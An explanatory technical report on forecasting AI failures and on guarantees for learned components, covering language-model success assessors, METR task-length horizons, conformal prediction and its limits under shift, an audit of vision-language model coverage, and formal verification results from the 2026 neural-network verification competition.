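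In another study, an assessor predicted whether four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model, would correctly reformat untidy data. Its Brier scores were 0.125 to 0.144, slightly worse than the 0.096 to 0.122 from the models' own confidence. For the largest model, forecasting its average accuracy every time would have scored about 0.21. But the assessor works before the language model runs, so a rejected task uses almost no compute.

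The researchers rejected tasks whose forecast chance of success was below 1 percent. This avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost 1.5 percent of the correct answers. The models' average accuracy was about 60 percent, so 1,000 tasks would include about 400 failures and 600 successes. The rule would remove 184 of the failures and 9 of the successes. Accuracy on the remaining tasks would rise to 73 percent, which still leaves more than a quarter of the accepted outputs wrong.

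Demand-profile methods describe each task by the abilities it requires. ADeLe, a 2025 method that Zhou and colleagues summarise, automatically rates tasks on 18 scales, such as knowledge, comprehension and quantitative reasoning. An assessor then learns from past results which levels of demand each language model can handle. In tests on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, the assessor had nearly perfect calibration and high discrimination, including on kinds of task absent from its training data. Discrimination is more useful than calibration for deciding when to defer. The profile may also show why a task is likely to fail, which a single confidence score can't do.

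People are poor at predicting when an AI will be wrong. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux (also summarised by Zhou and colleagues), participants' forecasts of an AI's success had an average Brier score of about 0.25, where lower is better. A calibrated predictor would have scored 0.15, and forecasting 50 percent every time would have done about as well as the participants did. Participants judged the AI as they would a person, so they distrusted it after one mistake on a question they found easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question.

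#### Separate estimates for each situation

For a component in a car, the useful features may be the weather and the light. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain into situations and estimate performance in each one. They tested an object detector on 10,000 driving images and counted how many of the people in the images it found.

| Conditions | People in the images | Share detected |
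|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The detector performs worse in fog than its average suggests, but it was tested on only 22 people in fog, and it detected 5 of them. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 8 to 45 percent, and it should be wider if several of these people appeared in the same image. The method adjusts for small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation, which moves the fog estimate from 5/22 to 6/24, or 25 percent. The detector missed the only truck that appeared on a foggy night, so the method estimates a detection rate of 33 percent for that situation instead of zero, and reports high uncertainty.

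The car must also identify which situation it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately misfiled some clear-day results under fog, the estimated detection rate in fog rose. Misfiling 1 percent of the clear-day cases would add about 42 people to the 22 originally filed under fog and raise the apparent detection rate there to about 50 percent. Even a correct estimate is the same for everyone in the fog, so it can justify slowing down but doesn't indicate which pedestrian the detector is about to miss.

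#### Task length

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, forecasts success from the time a task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers fit a logistic curve to an agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks. With the logarithm of task time as the input, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

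where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. The constant h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the forecast is an even chance. It measures difficulty, not how long the agent can run.

The horizon for GPT-5, a 2025 model, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, only one task in 32 would have six identical results, but about two thirds did. Most of the uncertainty near the horizon was therefore about which tasks GPT-5 could do, and a predictor that used better features than length could in principle remove it. Forecasting 50 percent for every one of these tasks gives a Brier score of 0.25. A predictor that distinguished all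 three groups, and forecast 50 percent only for the mixed one, could lower that to about 0.08.

A 50 percent chance of success is far below what safety engineering needs, and horizons at higher reliability are much shorter. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work, a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes implies a horizon of 44 minutes at 80 percent reliability and only 2 minutes at 99 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

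METR also warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and the latest models fail few of those tasks (METR, 2026). METR estimates that the 50 percent horizon has doubled about every 196 days, so a curve fitted to one model is soon of little use for predicting how its successors will perform. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike much ordinary work, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

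### Confident errors

All these methods miss some errors. In these cases, the model gives the wrong output a high probability, repeated runs agree, the input looks ordinary, and the task seems easy. Mehta's runs, for example, included many consistent mistakes.

Raising the confidence threshold may not remove these errors. In the hospital example, the model misread five of the 500 scans at its highest confidence level. Suppose that four of the five show the same harmless mark from a faulty scanner, which the model always classifies as a tumour. Suppose also that a finer confidence scale would place all four among the model's 200 most confident readings. Accepting only those 200 would discard 300 readings, only one of them wrong, and double the error rate from 1 to 2 percent.

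The hospital could find this out only by having someone check a sample of the confident readings. If it refers only the doubtful scans, the radiologist never sees the four mistakes, and the records will show no errors among the confident readings.

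## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Suppose the hospital's radiologist labels a random sample of all the scans, not just the doubtful ones. The hospital can then use conformal prediction, which replaces the model's single answer with a set of candidates, such as "tumour or cyst", and guarantees how often the set contains the true answer. The guarantee holds for any model, however opaque or badly calibrated.

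### From scores to sets

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, as described by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Engineers set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and then take four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly a candidate answer fits a case. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability the model gives to the label.
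2. Compute the score of the true label for every calibration case, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of misses to allow. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new case, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration scans and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new scan contains every label with a probability of at least 15 percent.

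| Tumour | Cyst | Scar | Healthy | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2% | 1% | 1% | Tumour |
| 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | Tumour, cyst |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 20% | All four |

If the model predicts a number, the score can be the distance between the predicted and true values. The output is then the range from the prediction minus the threshold to the prediction plus the threshold.

### Why the guarantee holds

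The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from the same population meet this condition.

Take the 99 calibration scores together with the score of the new scan's true label, and suppose that no two are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90/100. Whenever it is, it lies below the 90th smallest calibration score, and the set contains the true label. In general,

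P(set contains the true label) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The proof doesn't depend on any property of the model, so a poor model has the same coverage as a good one but needs larger sets to reach it. If the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the true one 90 percent of the time. Coverage therefore means little without the average set size, since a system that always lists every label has perfect coverage.

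The formula also limits the coverage that a small calibration set can support. The rank can't exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 cases for 90 percent coverage, 999 for 99.9 percent, and almost a billion for a miss rate of 10⁻⁹. With fewer cases, the method has to list every possible answer. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't avoid the enormous amount of testing that very low failure rates require.

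The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. Once it draws one, the threshold is fixed, and the true coverage may be higher or lower than 90 percent. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 6 percent of hospitals that followed the procedure correctly would have coverage below 85 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88 and 92 percent.

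When labeled data is scarce, full conformal prediction uses all of it for both training and calibration, but it has to refit the model for every candidate label of every new case. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) made this practical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The method first discards unlikely labels, then refits only a simple classifier on top of a fixed network, and adds about 30 milliseconds per image.

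### Average coverage and individual coverage

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, or coverage averaged over all cases. It doesn't apply to a particular patient, to a particular disease, or to the scans for which the set has only one label. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90 percent group A and 10 percent group B. If the sets always contain the true label for group A and never for group B, coverage is exactly 90 percent. The hospital's four scans with the scanner mark could all get the set "tumour", and any resulting misses would still be well within the number that α allows.

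Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10 to 15 mmHg. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95 percent of patients overall and wrong for everyone under 25. A patient would rather have conditional coverage:

P(range contains the outcome | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x

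where X is everything the doctor knows about the patient.

No method can usefully guarantee this without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, from earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, about methods that achieve conditional coverage whatever the distribution of the data. If the inputs vary continuously, the ranges from any such method have infinite expected length at almost every input, because a patient's exact combination of age, weight and blood values has almost certainly never occurred before. The data can't rule out that outcomes at exactly that point differ wildly from those of similar patients, so only an unlimited range is sure to cover them.

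A weaker aim is 95 percent coverage in every subgroup that contains at least a tenth of the patients. A crude way to get it is to demand 99.5 percent coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in a single tenth of the patients, that tenth has a miss rate of 0.5/10, or 5 percent. This makes the ranges very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better. The ranges have to be so wide because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

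Engineers can improve coverage within groups by naming the groups in advance and calculating a separate threshold for each from its own calibration cases. This guarantees coverage in every named group, provided each has enough labelled cases. They can also choose a score that adapts better to hard cases. Adaptive prediction sets (APS), for example, use a score that adds up the probabilities of all labels from the most likely down to the true one. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simpler score, 1 minus the label's probability, gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often.

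### An audit of vision-language models

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, August 2026) audited three families of vision-language models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, to measure how uneven coverage becomes when the images change. These models compare an image with short text descriptions, so they can sort images into categories a user has just named, without training on those categories.

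The researchers calibrated on half of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, with a coverage target of 90 percent. They applied the same thresholds to the other half and to several altered collections, and averaged the results over ten random splits. With APS, coverage was 87 to 89 percent on newly collected photographs and about 86 percent on sketches. It was 65 to 82 percent, depending on the model, on photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

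The 86 percent on sketches looks like a mild shortfall, but it was very unevenly spread. Each class had about 50 sketches. If the true coverage of every class were 90 percent, chance alone would almost never put a class below 70 percent. In fact 10 to 12 percent of classes were below that level, and in the worst classes the sets never contained the right label. (The paper also reports that 41 to 44 percent of classes fell short of 90 percent. This is weak evidence, because with 50 sketches each, about 38 percent of classes would do so by chance.)

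Sharma and Dutta tried several repairs. The table gives their results for CLIP on the sketches.

| Repair | Needs from the sketches | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 86% | 0% | 27 |
| A threshold for each class, from photographs | Nothing | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| Thresholds shared by similar classes | Nothing | 83% | 0% | 30 |
| Conf-OT, which realigns the scores of sketches with those of photographs | Unlabelled sketches | 90% | 0% | 28 |
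| A threshold for each class, from sketches | Labelled sketches | 91% | 75% | 39 |

Conf-OT corrected average coverage but did not improve coverage for the worst class. Treating the model's own best guesses on the sketches as true labels gave worse results, with average coverage of 61 to 71 percent. With the coverage target raised to 99.9 percent, coverage for CLIP's worst class rose to only 31 percent, and the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels.

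Only labelled sketches helped much, and many were needed. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in all, coverage for the worst class reached about 53 percent. With five or fewer per class, below the minimum of nine, every set had to list all 1,000 labels.

The other repairs failed because nothing the researchers measured on photographs identified the classes that would fail on sketches. A class's coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, but only 0.06 to 0.19 with its accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs. An engineer would therefore need labelled sketches to identify the failing classes. Without them, the engineer could still send every case with a large prediction set to a person. When the researchers kept only sets of up to five labels, coverage was 88 to 90 percent on the 47 to 74 percent of sketches that remained. They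 observed this coverage, but no theorem guarantees it, because selecting cases by set size changes the population.

None of this contradicts the conformal theorem, since sketches and photographs aren't exchangeable. But some classes had low coverage even without a shift. On ordinary photographs, average coverage matched the guarantee, while coverage for the worst class was only about 20 percent. On a collection of car photographs, CLIP had 90 percent coverage overall and 18 percent for the worst type of car.

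The models are a more serious limitation of the audit. CLIP dates from 2021, and the most accurate model labelled only 73 percent of sketches correctly. Larger versions of each family were more accurate, but 10 to 13 percent of classes still fell below the 70 percent level. Coverage followed accuracy closely, though, and almost no classes failed on a set of ordinary food photographs, which the models labelled with 88 to 92 percent accuracy. A much stronger model might have far fewer failing classes on sketches too.

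### Coverage when the data shift

Several versions of conformal prediction are designed for cases that aren't exchangeable with the calibration set. Each replaces exchangeability with another assumption or gives a weaker guarantee.

#### Weighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which adjusts for a change in the mix of inputs. Each calibration case gets a weight proportional to how common its input is in use relative to the calibration set. Suppose night images make up 10 percent of a detector's calibration set and 30 percent of its images in service. Each night image then gets a weight of 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each day image gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Engineers set the threshold using the weighted scores.

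The method assumes that engineers know these ratios, or can estimate them well, and that the relation between input and answer hasn't changed. It also can't make up for missing data, so if the calibration set contains no sketches, no weighting of photographs will represent them. Even when the assumptions hold, the weights reduce the effective sample size, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains. A common estimate of that size is (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 690 for 1,000 images with the weights above.

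#### Adjusting after each outcome

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès make no assumption about the data at all. After each case t, the system learns the true answer and updates its working miss rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which enlarges the next sets, and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine successes.

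The working rate can't drift far outside 0 to 1, because below 0 the set includes every answer and above 1 it includes none. So after T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). Starting from α₁ = 0.1, this limit is 9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000.

The guarantee applies only to average coverage over time. A car's system could meet it by being right on every clear day and wrong whenever it snows. The method also needs prompt feedback, which a weather forecaster gets every day but a hospital may not get for years.

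#### Allowing for a bounded change

Adversarially robust versions assume that each input may differ from an ordinary one by at most a distance ε, as when someone adds a faint pattern to an image. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes the earliest of these, by Gendler and colleagues, which averages the score over many copies of the input with random noise of standard deviation σ added. After the averaged score is rescaled, a change of size ε can raise it by at most ε/σ, so engineers raise the threshold by that amount. Any label that belonged in the set before the change then stays in it.

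The larger threshold makes the sets larger. Yan and colleagues later corrected a flaw in the guarantee, but according to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the corrected method often produces trivial sets. The bound must also suit the threat. A bound set for faint patterns doesn't cover a photograph turned into a sketch, because nearly every pixel changes.

Other methods put the limit on the whole distribution of scores. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) plan a robot's path among moving obstacles whose behaviour depends on something observable, such as traffic density. They calibrate on synthetic paths that a generative model produces for the current density. They then enlarge the resulting regions to allow for differences between synthetic and real paths, and the guarantee holds only while the difference stays within the limit they chose.

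#### Using data from the new setting

Unlabelled images are often easy to collect, and *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) describes a way to calibrate on them. The method uses the model's own predictions as labels where the model is confident and random labels where it isn't. Random labels usually fit badly, so they raise the threshold. On small photographs in ten classes, with a target of 80 percent, heavy noise reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 30 percent. The new method reached 78 percent, with about five of the ten labels in each set. On handwritten digits with heavy noise, it reached only 53 percent. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the mix of classes is unchanged and that the images have changed by a bounded amount. The guaranteed coverage falls below the target as the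 change or the model's errors grow.

If engineers can label some cases from the new setting, they can calibrate on those and recover the ordinary guarantee there. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use some of the new labels to train a second model that predicts where the old one fails, and calibrate on the rest. The prediction sets are then larger where the old model is unreliable, and average coverage is guaranteed as long as future cases resemble the newly labelled ones.

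### When acting on the prediction changes the data

Planners for robots and driverless cars can use conformal prediction to decide how much room to leave around people. A predictor forecasts a pedestrian's path, and the score is the largest distance between the forecast and actual positions at any moment. The threshold r is the radius of a tube around the forecast path, and the car plans a route that stays outside the tube by a fixed margin. If the new journey is exchangeable with the calibration journeys, the pedestrian stays inside the tube for the whole journey with probability at least 1 − α.

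But pedestrians react to cars. Suppose engineers calibrate with a cautious car and find that a small radius is enough. The car then drives closer to pedestrians, who step out of its way, so their paths no longer match the calibration data. If the engineers record new paths, they get a new radius, which changes the car's route again.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by reducing the radius in stages. They start with a radius large enough to be safe, drive a batch of journeys, and compute the threshold q from the recorded paths. They also assume a limit κ on people's reactions, such that changing the radius by one metre shifts anyone's path by at most κ metres. The next radius r′ must then be at least q + κ|r′ − r|. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the smallest safe choice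 is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation with small drones, the first radius was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first batch gave a q of 1.31 metres. The formula set the next radius at 3.82 metres instead of dropping it straight to 1.31. After a few more batches, the radius was about 1 metre.

The researchers also simulated a car and a pedestrian with a coverage target of 90 percent. When they calibrated only once, the pedestrian left the tube on almost every journey. Recalibrating after each batch without allowing for the reaction also gave coverage near zero at first, though it recovered once the radius settled. The staged method kept coverage at the target throughout. In the drone simulation, there were no collisions under any method, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid them, so that test doesn't show that the guarantee prevented any.

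In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) extend the approach to teams of robots, where changing one robot's safety margin alters the paths of the others. They compute one score per type of robot for each mission, so they can require, for example, that at least four of five robots keep track of a target. Their guarantee also depends on a limit to how much the scores can change when the margins change.

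Such a limit is easier to justify for robots than for people, because engineers can analyse a robot's control software. The simulated pedestrian moved away from the car according to a smooth formula, but a real one might keep walking in front of a car that is slowing down, yet jump back if the car slowed slightly less. A small κ does not allow for such an abrupt change, and a large κ keeps the radius close to its conservative starting value.

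## Proving properties of a neural network

A conformal guarantee allows a chosen share of misses. Formal verification aims for none, because it is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. If a network computes the function f, X is a region of inputs and C is a condition on the output, the claim to prove is

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies C

A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so the claim that every input in the set X produces an output satisfying condition C is either true or false. Nobody has to understand the parameters to settle it. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

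Engineers must first write X and C as conditions on numbers. They can't do this for "every image that shows a pedestrian", so most proofs about image classifiers concern a weaker property.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, such as the image of a school bus that AlexNet labelled an ostrich. Random testing rarely finds such alterations, but an attacker can search for them by calculating which small changes affect the network's scores the most.

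Local robustness rules them out around a particular image x. It requires the network to give the same label to every image that differs from x by at most ε in each brightness value:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, label(x′) = label(x)

Brightness usually has 256 levels, so an ε of 1/255 lets each value move one level up or down. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, which gives 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof can cover all of these images, which are too many to test individually.

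### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Most of the networks that researchers verify use the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1 shows how a verifier works:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) for inputs a and b between 0 and 1, and engineers need to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. In bound propagation, the verifier calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is valid but too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1, because y is the gap between the two inputs. Bound propagation gives a looser bound because it tracks the range of each difference separately, ignoring that the differences are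 opposites and can't both be positive.

Splitting the problem into two cases recovers that fact. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first ReLU is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

In branch and bound, the verifier bounds the output on a region and drops the region if the bound proves the property there. Otherwise it splits the region, either by dividing an input's range or by fixing the sign of one ReLU's input, and repeats the process on each part. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice many ReLUs need no split, because their input keeps the same sign throughout a small region. But no known method is fast on every network, because even one hidden layer can encode logic puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly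 in general.

Tighter bounds reduce the splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both terms gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The differences cancel, so the verifier finds the true maximum without splitting. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds like these on graphics chips and uses branch and bound when those bounds aren't tight enough.

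### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to issue its turn advisories. Each network takes five inputs that describe the relative position, headings and speeds of the drone and another aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking a property on one network took from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish.

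The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools in this annual competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, each of which is a specific encounter between two aircraft that engineers can examine.

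The competition ranked 13 tools, up from the seven listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94 percent. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

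The 94 percent figure doesn't apply to networks in general, because almost a third of the checks were on sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and the people who propose checks often choose them to suit the tools and time limits. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five groups of networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
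| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have about one 1,900th as many parameters as VGG16, and their designers had cut them to two or three layers, which left them only about 60 percent accurate. Yet more than a third of their checks remained unsettled. A transformer multiplies values that both depend on the input, and this is harder to bound than a ReLU. The proposers had also removed the images for which a simple method could already prove robustness, so the harder ones remained.

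VGG16's perfect result covers very little, because each of its 18 checks concerns only small changes to one photograph. Some checks allow all 150,528 brightness values to change, but the narrowest allow only one. Each value has 256 levels, so an engineer could settle one of the narrowest checks by running the network 256 times.

The traffic-sign result is more worrying for carmakers. In 45 checks that allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels, no tool proved any robustness property for those three networks, and α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 36.

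Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One group of competition networks, trained this way on small photographs in ten classes, labelled 84 to 85 percent of test images correctly. With ε at 2/255, α,β-CROWN could prove that 60 to 66 percent were both correct and robust. Networks trained for an ε of 8/255 labelled about 57 percent correctly, and about 35 percent were proved correct and robust. For one of the wider networks, 14 percent of the checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

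Language models are much larger than any of these networks. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verifiers to handle usefully.

### Wrong proofs and rounding

Verifiers can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and eight of the 13 tools lost points for incorrect results. Agate had 955, largely because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported. α,β-CROWN had one and Vibecheck had none. Anyone can expose a bad counterexample by running the network on it, so it does little harm. A false proof is more dangerous because it stands until someone finds an input that violates the property.

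A false proof about the vision transformers could escape notice, because the rules accept a claimed proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, and the people who proposed the checks had already removed the images for which they could find one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Some of ACT's 77 extra proofs are probably unsound, given its results elsewhere. It settled only 49 of the 200 checks on the classifiers for 100 kinds of object, and in another set of checks it gave incorrect results for seven of the eight properties that were false.

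Two other sets of checks test for this problem directly. One encodes logic puzzles whose answers the organisers know, and the other contains counterexamples hidden where standard searches are unlikely to find them. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

Rounding can undermine a logically correct proof. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds the results. If the exact output is below a limit by only one part in a billion, the rounded output may exceed the limit.

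Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when judging counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting a slightly relaxed version of it. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn a proof only if its input met the constraints exactly and its output violated the property in a fixed reference run. If the output qualified only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earned its points but did not overturn the other tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its numbers, so borderline cases have no answer that holds for every implementation.

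A proof that assumes exact numbers can still apply to a real network, which rounds them, if engineers prove the property with a margin larger than the worst rounding error. They can also use a verifier that allows for rounding, as the tool PyRAT does on ordinary processors. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far in saying that conclusions based on exact numbers are completely irrelevant to real networks.

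### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large to verify, randomized smoothing offers a statistical certificate. As in Gendler and colleagues' version of conformal prediction, the engineer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, but then takes the network's most common label instead of an average score. If that label has a probability p above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance

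R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, then by the rule of three, p is at least 0.997 with 95 percent confidence. With σ at 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, R is then about 1.37. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a VGG16 image equally, this distance allows a change of less than one brightness level per value.

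The method only needs to run the network, so it works for any design and size. But it takes 1,000 runs per image, and the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which is usually less accurate than the original network because it classifies noisy images.

### Robustness and correct perception

A network is locally robust around an image if it gives very similar images the same label. This helps only if that label is right and the images the network receives in use are close to ones that engineers have already checked. A network that labels every image "car" is perfectly robust, and a classifier that recognises bears by the snow around them could pass a robustness check on every photograph in its test set.

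In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues conclude that existing verification methods can't provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. They define reliability as robustness combined with generalisation (correct outputs on new inputs), and measure it over the operational profile. They consider an absolute guarantee infeasible because the environment is uncertain. Instead, they propose pairing the network with a monitor that rejects doubtful inputs, and making a statistical claim, with a stated confidence, that the pair's error rate is below a limit. They leave part of the mathematics for this claim to future work.

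Current proofs also cover regions that are tiny by everyday standards. One set of 100 competition checks tests whether an indoor robot's classifier keeps its label when the camera moves, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them. But the camera turns by only on the order of a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, or shifts by on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in less than a millionth of a second.

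A more promising approach describes the region by what the image shows. In a set of checks on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway, a second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the image generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 checks, proving in 59 of them that the steering command stayed close to that of a simple linear model. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce from the inputs in each check, but not images with details it never draws, such as a puddle or a shadow.

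The objection is much weaker when a network's inputs are physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu. Other competition networks control machines described by two to six numbers, and their proofs cover every state within stated limits. These are the strongest results in the field for a safety engineer, because the region they cover can match the whole operational design domain. The proofs still depend on a description of the machine. In one set of checks on a drone's stability, a small network represents the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to the real drone only to the extent that the network describes its motion accurately.

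### World models and "guaranteed safe" AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof from a drone to AI systems in general. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof would then concern outcomes people care about instead of changes to pixels.

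A verifier might be able to check a program extracted from the network instead of analysing the network itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated method extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Tegmark argues that highly capable AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is.

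Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 percent of the risk to software.

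Dickson doubts that anyone can build adequate world models for the most serious threats. Predicting whether an arbitrary DNA sequence would harm people might require simulating years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A reader of Dickson's essay objected that the proposal was narrower, since it included DNA synthesisers that provably can't make listed pathogens. This property is much easier to prove because it concerns a machine and a list, but it gives no protection against pathogens missing from the list.

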